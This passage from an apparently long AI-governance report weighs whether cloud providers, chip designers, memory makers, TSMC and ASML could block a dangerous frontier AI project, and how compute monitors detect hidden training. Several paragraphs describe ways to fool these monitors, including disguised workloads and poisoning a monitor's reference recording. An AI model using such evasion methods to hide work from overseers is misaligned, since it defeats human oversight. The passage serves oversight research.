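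The individual suppliers matter more than the total when counting correction points. The minimums below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from the amendment, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The SpaceX figure comes from the October filing, as read by Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Spending per year |
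|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | about $16.5 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | about $37 billion at full delivery |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | about $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | about $6.7 billion |

In October, Google's minimum was still $114.5 billion. With that figure, the four commitments add up to the $389.9 billion that Kahn gives for these suppliers, so his count agrees with the filing. An earlier report put the Google commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not determine whether that figure covered the same agreements.

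The SpaceX commitment is the least firm, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice after an initial period. It has also grown the fastest. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described payments of $1.25 billion a month. Under further agreements made by October, payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

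### Who would have to refuse Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and it would have lost most of its compute if both had refused to supply it. It added CoreWeave in April 2026 and SpaceX in May, and its Microsoft contract began in November. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Anthropic has also committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. Like OpenAI, Anthropic now has at least six suppliers.

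Some other companies in the prospectus should not count yet. Nscale and Lambda have signed contracts to supply Anthropic, but Nscale still needs financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding It Up* that Nscale's commitments from the AI labs come to 3,133 times its yearly revenue. A company like this might become a large supplier, but it couldn't replace Google or Amazon this winter. Anthropic also plans to fill its own data centres with leased chips.

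Having many suppliers helps a lab only if it can move its work between them. Anthropic's suppliers offer different chips (Trainium at Amazon, TPUs at Google and Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX), which makes moving work harder. According to Forlini, Anthropic says it has spent years building software that assigns work to different chips and clouds, and that this reduces its dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic probably can't move everything quickly, but if one cloud refused to serve it, the refusal would hurt it less than it would hurt a lab tied to one kind of chip.

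If we use the size of Anthropic's four main commitments as a proxy for compute, Google, SpaceX and Amazon each provide around 30% of its supply and Microsoft about 11%, so any two of the first three could cut off more than half of it. Measured by yearly spending, SpaceX alone could cut off half, because at full delivery Anthropic will pay it more per year than it owes the other three combined in an average year. But Anthropic says that compute bought at short notice costs much more than compute under its long contracts, and the SpaceX deal may carry a large premium, so yearly spending exaggerates SpaceX's share. The table below therefore uses total commitments.

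| Compute left to the lab | Refusals needed for OpenAI | For Anthropic | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Less than a tenth | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| None | at least 6 | at least 6 | at least 8 |

Stopping both labs through their suppliers takes three refusals, while persuading the labs themselves takes two decisions. Three is fewer than the sum of the first two columns because the labs share suppliers. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft refused, for example, both labs would have less than half of their compute left. The number is still three even if SpaceX provides half of Anthropic's supply, because two of OpenAI's suppliers would also have to refuse.

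The claim still fails when the other three developers are included. Google, Meta and SpaceX would each have to agree to stop their own labs. If Google and SpaceX also refused to supply Anthropic, that alone would leave it with less than half of its computing capacity. Doing the same to OpenAI would require refusals from two of its three large suppliers, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. In total, five companies would have to act to restrict five labs. To leave every lab with less than a tenth of its capacity, all six large owners would have to act: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Relying on cloud providers therefore would not reduce the number of companies that must agree voluntarily, although it provides a way to stop OpenAI or Anthropic if one of them will not stop itself.

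The trend also counts against the claim. Each of the two big labs that rent compute has spread its business over more suppliers, so more companies would have to refuse service to stop either one. This has happened even though the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute has risen, which might suggest that control is passing to fewer companies.

### Could a refused lab rent elsewhere?

If a lab that lost its suppliers could find new ones, the true blocking sets would be larger than those in the table. There appears to be plenty of compute elsewhere. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20%. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, as the newsletter assumes, the five labs' 6.1 million left almost 10 million for everyone else, enough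 for five fleets the size of OpenAI's.

But most of that compute is already used for recommender systems, other companies' language models, and models for images, biology and robotics, so the newsletter warns against treating it as available to the labs. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, a sign that buyers were already competing for the existing supply.

The five hyperscalers also own most of the world's AI compute. If all five refused OpenAI, it would have to turn to the 29% that belongs to others, or about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. It would need 38% of that to replace the 1.74 million it was using. The 29% includes SpaceX's data centres, Chinese companies' chips, and CoreWeave's chips, some of which OpenAI was already renting. A single training run on 250,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 5% of the 4.6 million.

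In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices that helped push it into an operating loss, Rijo reports. Much of this probably came from SpaceX. One unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5.03 billion that quarter, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. So a lab with enough money can find a lot of compute quickly if another company has spare capacity and is willing to sell it. But none of Anthropic's main suppliers had refused to serve it, so it only had to add to its existing compute, not replace it.

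The share of compute outside the big labs may also shrink. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This is not a forecast, since growth at that pace would require enormous investment. But if their share rose that far, a lab that lost its main clouds could no longer replace them at any price, because the rest of the world would not have enough chips.

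## Count the chip makers: from Nvidia to TSMC and ASML

The cloud providers all depend on a much shorter list of chip companies, so the case for acting upstream should get stronger further up the supply chain. Producing a new AI chip takes specialised design software, as well as chip design, memory, packaging, manufacture and EUV lithography.

### One index for every step

Akimitsu used 2025 market figures to calculate the HHI for each of these steps that had enough data. The table also lists the effective numbers. For comparison, the cloud market's effective number is 7.1.

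| Step | Largest share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | none given | |
| Leading-edge manufacture | 92% (Taiwan) | none given | |

Akimitsu follows three conventions meant to keep each HHI from overstating concentration. First, as described earlier, Akimitsu adds nothing for the firms grouped as "others". Second, shares are fractions of the published market total, or of the listed firms' total if that is larger, so no share can exceed 100%. Third, Akimitsu uses the newest version of any figure a source has revised, which matters only for the minerals.

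For chips, only the treatment of "others" could change the concentration figures. It makes little difference in packaging: if a single firm held the 10% of the market outside TSMC, the HHI would rise from 8,100 to 8,200 and the effective number of firms would still be 1.2. In design software, shares of 31%, 30% and 13% would give an HHI of exactly 2,030 if the remaining 26% were left out. If one company held that 26%, the HHI would be about 2,700 and the effective number 3.7.

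Akimitsu also grades each figure by how directly it was observed, from official counts to proxies. Several chip figures are estimates by analysts and trade trackers, so they are less reliable than the official mineral statistics. The EUV score follows from ASML being the only seller, so it isn't really a measurement.

### What a market share leaves out

A firm's market share doesn't measure its power to block a customer, as the earlier cloud examples showed. Akimitsu accepts a version of this objection, citing the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a firm with a large share may have little power over prices if others can easily enter the market or if the buyer is powerful too. To test the objection at each layer, we need to know what share of the supply one dangerous project would require.

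The GPT-6 Astra run used an estimated 250,000 H100-equivalents or more. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD add up to about 3.8 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. The Astra run would have needed less than 7% of that, so a supplier with a 7% share of its layer could provide enough for such a run in three months if it put that customer first. Sales have been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the share needed is probably smaller now.

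The number of firms that must act therefore depends on the goal. Slowing the whole industry may require only the largest firm in a layer to act, because the others can't replace most of its output. Keeping one determined lab from getting enough new chips for one large run can require nearly every firm in the layer to act.

### Chip design

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the chips that frontier labs use. Replacing a designer is hard because a rival chip has to perform well and developers have to adapt their software to it. Google started using its first TPU in 2015, and ten years later its chips made up about a fifth of new AI compute.

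Akimitsu gives the largest firm, presumably Nvidia, an 86% share, which implies an HHI of at least 7,396 and an effective number of firms of at most 1.4. But in Epoch AI's data, Nvidia supplied 62% of new AI compute from January to September 2025, Google 19%, Amazon 10%, AMD 5% and Huawei 4%. The HHI is then about 4,330 and the effective number 2.3.

Most of the gap seems to come from measuring money instead of computing power. Nvidia's B300 cost buyers around $43,000, or about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, while Google paid its supplier only about $5,000 per H100-equivalent for the TPU v7. Measured by spending, Nvidia's share over the same nine months was 77%, or 84% excluding Huawei, which is close to Akimitsu's figure. Estimates that count only chips sold on the open market can also leave out Google's TPUs entirely, which had the capacity of almost four million H100s by the end of 2025,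 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Computing power is the better measure for counting correction points, but it also has weaknesses. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the Amazon figures are the least certain. The dataset also leaves out some smaller designers, so the true effective number may be slightly above 2.3.

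If Nvidia stopped selling, the industry would lose more than 60% of its new compute. But in the third quarter of 2025, Google and Amazon each produced more than the 250,000 H100-equivalents needed for an Astra-sized run, and AMD produced about 200,000. A lab could still get that much compute within a few months unless all four companies refused to supply it. Four companies is only one fewer than the five labs that would have to be persuaded instead, and Google is in both groups.

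Some less famous companies also have influence over the chip supply. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, but Broadcom turns it into a physical design and places the orders with TSMC, as Epoch AI explains. Amazon gets similar help from Marvell and Alchip, among others. Broadcom could therefore interrupt the supply of TPUs without Google's consent, at least until Google found another partner. This gives outsiders another way to cut off TPUs, but cutting off all AI chips would also require Nvidia, Amazon and AMD to refuse.

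### Design software

A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many to place by hand. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the circuits and check that the chip will work before manufacturing. The three main suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Their products all grew out of companies founded in the 1980s and have to match the rules of each foundry's manufacturing process, so a newcomer would need many years and the foundries' cooperation.

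This step has an effective number between 3.7 and 4.9, which makes it the least concentrated of those for which Akimitsu has an index. It is also a poor place to stop a lab quickly, because a foundry can keep making chips from a finished design even if the designer then loses its software. Refusals by the EDA companies would delay the next generation of chips, but a designer with one working chip could keep ordering more of it.

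### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory gets its speed from connections that run vertically through each stack of memory chips. Of its three makers, SK Hynix leads with 57% of the market, and an HHI of 4,174 implies that the other two hold about 22% and 21%. SK Hynix made the first such memory in 2013. Micron, already one of the world's largest memory companies, began selling its own in 2020 and had about a fifth of the market in 2025. A company with no experience of making memory would presumably need much longer.

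Each generation of chips also needs more of this memory. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four big American designers spent on chip components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Unlike gallium, memory is a large enough part of the cost that its price matters too.

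All three makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines for them. During such a shortage, SK Hynix alone could cut the supply of new AI chips by more than half, because Samsung and Micron would have no spare capacity to fill the gap.

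The shortage does much less to stop a single project. Samsung and Micron each have around three times the 7% share that an Astra-sized run would require, and a rich enough customer could pay either company to delay deliveries to others. Blocking the project would require all three suppliers to refuse, which is still fewer companies than five labs.

### Advanced packaging

The usual method of joining memory to the processor is TSMC's CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The processor and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with short, very dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025.

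TSMC increased its capacity from around 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a foundry makes many chips at once.) That shows how fast an experienced company can expand, but a newcomer would also have to learn the process and win customers' trust. Winning that trust may be getting more important. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the analyst newsletter techsoda, argues that capacity became less scarce in the first half of 2026 and that certification became the tighter limit.

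Intel's rival method, EMIB, links chips through small silicon bridges inside the package. *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use EMIB for chips it designs itself. EMIB could become a second route to a finished AI chip, though nothing suggests that Microsoft will stop buying chips packaged by TSMC.

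TSMC has a 90% share of packaging, but the remaining 10% is more than the 7% needed for an Astra-sized run every three months. Other packaging companies could therefore finish enough processors for such a run, if they could handle the same ones and get hold of them. TSMC makes nearly all of those processors, so its power to block a run depends more on manufacturing than on packaging. The index scores TSMC's two roles as two layers, although they amount to one decision.

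### Is TSMC the only manufacturer?

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares give an HHI of at least 5,320, equivalent to at most 1.9 effective foundries.

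This market is too broad for our purposes because it includes simple chips for cars and household appliances. Frontier AI chips are made at advanced nodes, here meaning the 3- to 5-nanometre generations of manufacturing technology. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the wafers at these nodes, so the HHI is at least 8,100 and the effective number is at most 1.2. Akimitsu's 92% is Taiwan's share, not TSMC's, so it doesn't give a company-level index.

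But even a 90% share wouldn't make TSMC indispensable if customers could move their orders. In 2025 the four big American chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced-node wafers, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and other products. Foundries other than TSMC made about 10% of advanced-node wafers, enough by volume alone to supply most of the AI processors those designers needed. The processors for a single Astra-sized run would have taken less than 1% of a quarter's wafers.

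The main obstacle to switching foundries is time. Engineers fit the physical design of a processor to one foundry's process, so moving it to another means redoing much of the layout, testing it and learning to manufacture it with few defects. Keeping defects low is harder for AI processors because they are unusually large, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. After that, about 16 weeks pass between making a processor and shipping the finished chip. The whole move would probably take well over a year.

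Samsung is the more established alternative. *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026* (Farooqui, 2026) reports that Samsung won significant new orders in 2026 but remains far behind TSMC. Its foundry's second-quarter revenue was $3.26 billion, against roughly $40.2 billion for TSMC. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports that Samsung also raised its prices for advanced processes, and that some of its new work was on the base chips of high-bandwidth memory stacks. In 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI chips. Samsung can evidently attract designers of advanced chips, but its foundry makes none of the main chips that frontier labs train on.

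Intel has made its own processors for decades and now wants to manufacture chips for others. On 18 November 2026 its chief executive said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process. The customer, whom Intel did not name, will use an improved version called 18A-P. Stan (2026) reports in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that 18A-P entered risk production in June, the stage in which a manufacturer makes small batches to prove that a process works. Stan points out that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel did not explain how the new deal differs.

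*Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) cites a CNBC report that described the signing as a milestone in Intel's five-year effort to compete with TSMC. Intel has not disclosed how many chips the customer wants or when mass production will start. If a company with Intel's experience and factories needs more than five years to become a serious alternative, a new company would surely need longer.

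For now, TSMC is in effect the sole manufacturer of frontier AI processors, so the smallest blocking set at this layer is one. That set could grow without much effect on the index. If Samsung and Intel each learned to make one good frontier AI chip while TSMC kept 90% of the market, the effective number would still be about 1.2, but blocking an Astra-sized run would require all three companies to refuse.

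### Is ASML the only way to print them?

An EUV machine produces light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of tin, then directs it onto the wafer with extremely precise mirrors. Japan's Nikon and Canon sell only older kinds of lithography machine. A second EUV supplier is unlikely to appear within the next few years because the technology took so long to develop.

ASML also depends on sole suppliers. Two German companies supply key parts: Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf makes the laser that hits the tin. Either could halt production of new EUV machines by refusing to supply ASML. The smallest blocking set for new machines is therefore one company, and at least three companies (ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf) could each block production alone. If the three decide independently, a block is more likely than if only one company could do it.

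But blocking new EUV machines would not stop the production of AI chips, because TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers could keep using the machines they already own, as long as they could maintain them. TSMC could even make more AI chips without buying another machine, by turning away makers of phones and PCs. The big American designers used so few of the advanced wafers in 2025 that TSMC had room to expand their supply several times over this way. Epoch AI expects that room to shrink as AI takes a growing share of advanced capacity.

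Manufacturers can also fall back on older machines. TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip until 2022, without EUV. By Epoch AI's measure, an A100 has about a third of an H100's capacity and an eighth of a B200's. Matching the Astra run's 250,000 H100-equivalents would take around 800,000 A100s, with correspondingly high power and networking costs. That is impractical for a lab that can buy newer chips, but it might be practical for a lab that can't.

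An index of 10,000 therefore overstates ASML's power in the short run. ASML could limit how much new manufacturing capacity the world adds, but it couldn't stop TSMC from making the next batch of chips.

### How many would have to refuse

The table shows how many refusals it would take at each layer to achieve each of two aims. It counts only new chips and leaves out Chinese manufacturers.

| Layer | To cut new supply by more than half | To deny one lab enough for an Astra-sized run |
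|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 1 (Nvidia) | 4 (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD) |
| Design software | not possible soon | not possible soon |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1 (SK Hynix) | 3 (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) |
| Manufacture and packaging | 1 (TSMC) | 1 (TSMC) |
| EUV lithography | not possible soon | not possible soon |

The claim that there are fewer correction points upstream is weak for cloud providers, because restricting all five labs through them would take five companies, as many as persuading the labs themselves. The claim is only slightly stronger for chip designers if the aim is to stop one determined lab. It is stronger for memory, and strongest for manufacturing, where a refusal by TSMC alone would cut off new chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, affecting all five labs.

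The strength of the claim also depends on how one counts the labs. The fairer comparison uses the effective number of 4.5, based on the compute that the five largest labs use, and by that measure the labs are far less concentrated than chip manufacturing, where TSMC dominates. Akimitsu's index for the model layer is about 1,150, an effective number of 8.7, which makes the contrast larger. But it measures how much customers use each provider's models on one platform, and it includes many providers that are not at the frontier.

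## Check what each supplier can see and stop

TSMC alone could cut off new chips for all five labs, but people worried about one dangerous project will usually want to stop only that project. A supplier can do this only if it can detect the project and can act against it without hurting its other customers. Cloud providers come closest to meeting both conditions.

### Four roles for a cloud

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and labs, much as banks act as intermediaries in helping governments catch money launderers.

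As a *securer*, the cloud provider protects a lab's models from theft with guards, firewalls and up-to-date firmware. Heim and colleagues expect a careful provider to keep out opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. Security matters for correction because a stolen model can run on computers that the lab's suppliers don't control.

As a *record keeper*, a cloud provider stores information about who its customers are and how much computing they use. Providers already keep these records to bill customers and fix faults. After an accident, the records could help investigators trace a system to its developer.

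A *verifier* checks customers' claims. For example, if a customer says it is training several small models, the cloud provider can look for signs that the customer is training a single large model.

An *enforcer* acts on violations. A cloud provider can close an account, switch off one job, reduce the number of chips available, or withhold a large cluster until the customer proves it has notified the government. Providers routinely close accounts. Stopping a particular model is harder because the provider usually can't see which model a job is running.

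### What billing data can show

According to Heim and colleagues, cloud providers can probably work out how much computing a large job used, and what type of work it was, without reading the customer's code or data.

The amount comes from billing records, which customers can hardly falsify:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Heim and colleagues estimate that around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, meaning 34% of their peak speed, perform 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, the 250,000 H100-equivalents estimated for the GPT-6 Astra run would pass 10²⁶ in about three weeks. A total calculated this way is an upper limit for any single project, since a customer may divide its chips among several.

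To identify the type of work a customer is running, a cloud provider can look at power use, traffic between machines and how busy each chip is. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the outside internet. The provider could ask customers to declare their work, compare each declaration with these signs and investigate any mismatch. In six interviews, large and small providers said they often collected such data already.

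The type and amount of computing a project uses don't show whether it is dangerous. Two training runs of the same size can look identical to a cloud provider even if only one produces a model that its developer can't control. The provider could check that a lab had paused training or stayed below an agreed limit, but someone with access to the model would have to judge the danger.

Confidential computing might narrow this gap. It runs code in a sealed part of the chip, so a customer could prove one fact about a job, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this use in commercial data centres.

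### Knowing the customer

Banks have to check who their clients are before moving money for them. Egan and Heim (2023) propose extending this duty to cloud providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The US government would set a threshold in total computing operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Cloud providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile.

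Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in the export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. They opposed a complete ban on renting because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip or control its use once it has left the country.

An identity check adds little for a well-known lab, because Microsoft and Oracle already know who OpenAI is. The check would matter more if a lab lost its suppliers and tried to rent computing power through a shell company.

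The main American attempt to make these duties law covered only foreign customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for cloud providers to report foreigners who used their machines to train powerful models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. American labs had to report their own training runs. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed rule also rested on an order from Trump's first term, but *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) still described it as a draft that autumn.

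The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold. It presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the resulting duties fall mainly on the model's developer (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). American clouds therefore seem to have no AI-specific duty to verify or stop a domestic lab's work, though they must still obey sanctions, warrants and court orders.

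### Can anyone reliably recognise training?

Earlier classifiers distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer. Researchers have since tested classifiers on people who try to hide what they are doing.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings built into Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use, to tell training from other work. The readings were taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. A chip that serves customers all day produces 2,880 half-minute samples, so that error rate would produce about 88 false flags a day, and a cloud provider would need to see repeated signs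 of training before acting.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. The classifier caught only 43–87% of new disguises when the evader could study how it worked, but at least 99.6% when training was spread over several GPUs. The multi-GPU result is more relevant to frontier labs, although the tests used at most eight GPUs.

Training is hard to hide because it takes extra energy. When a model answers a question, data passes through it once. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each of the model's parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training uses about three times as much energy as ordinary use on the same amount of data. An evader can spread this energy use over time but can't avoid it.

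But whoever controls the machine can forge its built-in readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising the work, and their classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them. The fourth mixed small updates to the model with long stretches of ordinary use, and the classifier caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for a brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

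The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. An evader would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on schedule, which would make a frontier run easier to spot in the billing records.

A third study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), tested a monitor that recorded what permitted work looks like and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine evidence from many chips.

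Kimpson also found a way to stop the monitor from detecting hidden training. The monitor sets its alarm level so that 5% of the samples in a reference recording would exceed it. If training makes up 5% of that recording, the level rises until hidden training no longer exceeds it. Adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work was enough to make the monitor miss one hidden run completely. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. An inspector would therefore have to control what the chips do during the recording.

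There is now fairly strong evidence that training can be recognised on small machines, but none of these studies tested a cluster of frontier size. All of them also test whether a chip is training a model, which a frontier lab would normally admit. Their methods are most useful once a lab has agreed to stop training or a government has ordered it to.

### Chips that report on themselves

Nvidia knows who buys its chips, but it normally can't see what buyers do with them. Chip designers could build in ways to find out, starting with each chip's location.

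Scher and Thiergart describe a location check in which trusted servers send a chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance from the server has an upper limit:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, and using several servers can narrow down its position. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could have a device in Singapore answer for a chip in Shanghai, so the check depends on the chip's protection against tampering. Inspectors could also visit data centres and count the chips, which needs no new technology but requires access to the buildings.

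Location checks are suited to detecting smuggling, because a chip in the wrong country is a violation whatever it is doing. They wouldn't reveal a dangerous project in a data centre where the chips are supposed to be. To address such projects, Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with a declared job, or control which other chips that chip communicates with. They also suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips (128, for example), so that the group could still serve a text model but not take part efficiently in a large training run. They think this limit would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the chips and monitoring.

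Such a limit would be more precise than refusing to sell chips, because it would stop one kind of work and allow another. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but they expected most of the mechanisms in their report to need years of research.

Rahman and Tajdari mention another proposal, in which a chip's firmware would check for a licence before letting the chip run. If licences expired, whoever issued them could stop chips already sold, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of control through sales. But hackers or a hostile government might try to seize control of the licensing system.

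Some of the necessary technology is already on the market. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, and several generations of Nvidia's GPUs have provided the readings that Rahman and Tajdari use. It is less clear from Nvidia's public statements whether it could add location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible.

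Those requirements are in the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and Foster co-sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill. It is one of three chip-security bills under consideration.

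The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose location signals or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman objects that owners who can predict an inspection can move their chips beforehand.

The passage Rehman quotes applies to chips sent to or moved within a foreign country, so it wouldn't cover the Texas site where OpenAI trained Astra. Even if the bill passes, it will mainly show where exported chips have gone.

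### Orders, parts and servicing

TSMC knows who designed each chip it makes, so it can refuse to make one design and keep making others. If it stopped making Google's TPUs, for example, DeepMind and Anthropic would suffer more than OpenAI. But it can't single out a lab that uses Nvidia's standard chips, because Nvidia sells the same chips to all its customers.

OpenAI was using about 11% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If new chips were going to users in the same proportions, a general refusal by TSMC would deny other users roughly eight units of compute for every unit it denied OpenAI.

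ASML is further from the labs. It can refuse to sell a manufacturer new machines, spare parts or servicing. Withholding parts and servicing is a stronger threat than only refusing new orders, because machines already in the factory would eventually stop. But the machines that print AI processors mostly print chips for phones, PCs and other products, so most of the lost production would be unrelated to AI. ASML could limit the damage by cutting off only one manufacturer, but it couldn't choose which of that manufacturer's chips to stop.

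Upstream companies could target a lab more precisely by making their sales conditional. TSMC could keep making Nvidia's chips only if Nvidia refused to supply any cloud that served that lab. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments similarly give clouds access to advanced chips only if the clouds follow oversight rules. Such conditions would combine the small number of companies upstream with the clouds' ability to switch off one customer. But every company in between would have to comply, and the clouds would have to believe that TSMC or a government was prepared to cut off their chips, a much blunter measure.

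### Privacy and the US Constitution

A cloud provider that monitors its customers may reveal trade secrets or personal data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption that keeps even their own staff from reading a customer's data. Lu argues that the Constitution would limit any American law meant to undo this protection.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and it can also cover a company that searches on the government's behalf. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court held that the amendment doesn't protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller has given them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing use the same way, since customers share them with the cloud provider in the ordinary course of business. Encrypted models and training data are more like the contents of a locked box, so a customer could reasonably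 expect them to stay private. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encryption doesn't create a reasonable expectation of privacy, and Lu notes that courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Lu thinks it would allow a law requiring cloud providers to report plain facts, such as the size and date of a training run. A duty to judge whether a model could help malicious users would be harder to defend, because it would require an opinion that the provider may be unable to form. A law that made providers write software to break their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. The FBI demanded similar software from Apple in 2016 to get into an iPhone, but it found another way in before the courts could decide.

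The best reply is to ask cloud providers only for each customer's identity and the type and amount of computing they use, as Heim and colleagues propose. Lu recommends much the same, but acknowledges that a scheme becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. The facts a government can most easily demand reveal the least about danger. Still, if the government already has evidence against a project from a whistleblower or a safety test, the provider can switch off the model without inspecting it. A provider also has more freedom when it acts for its own business reasons, such as enforcing its terms of service.

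### When the lab owns the data centre

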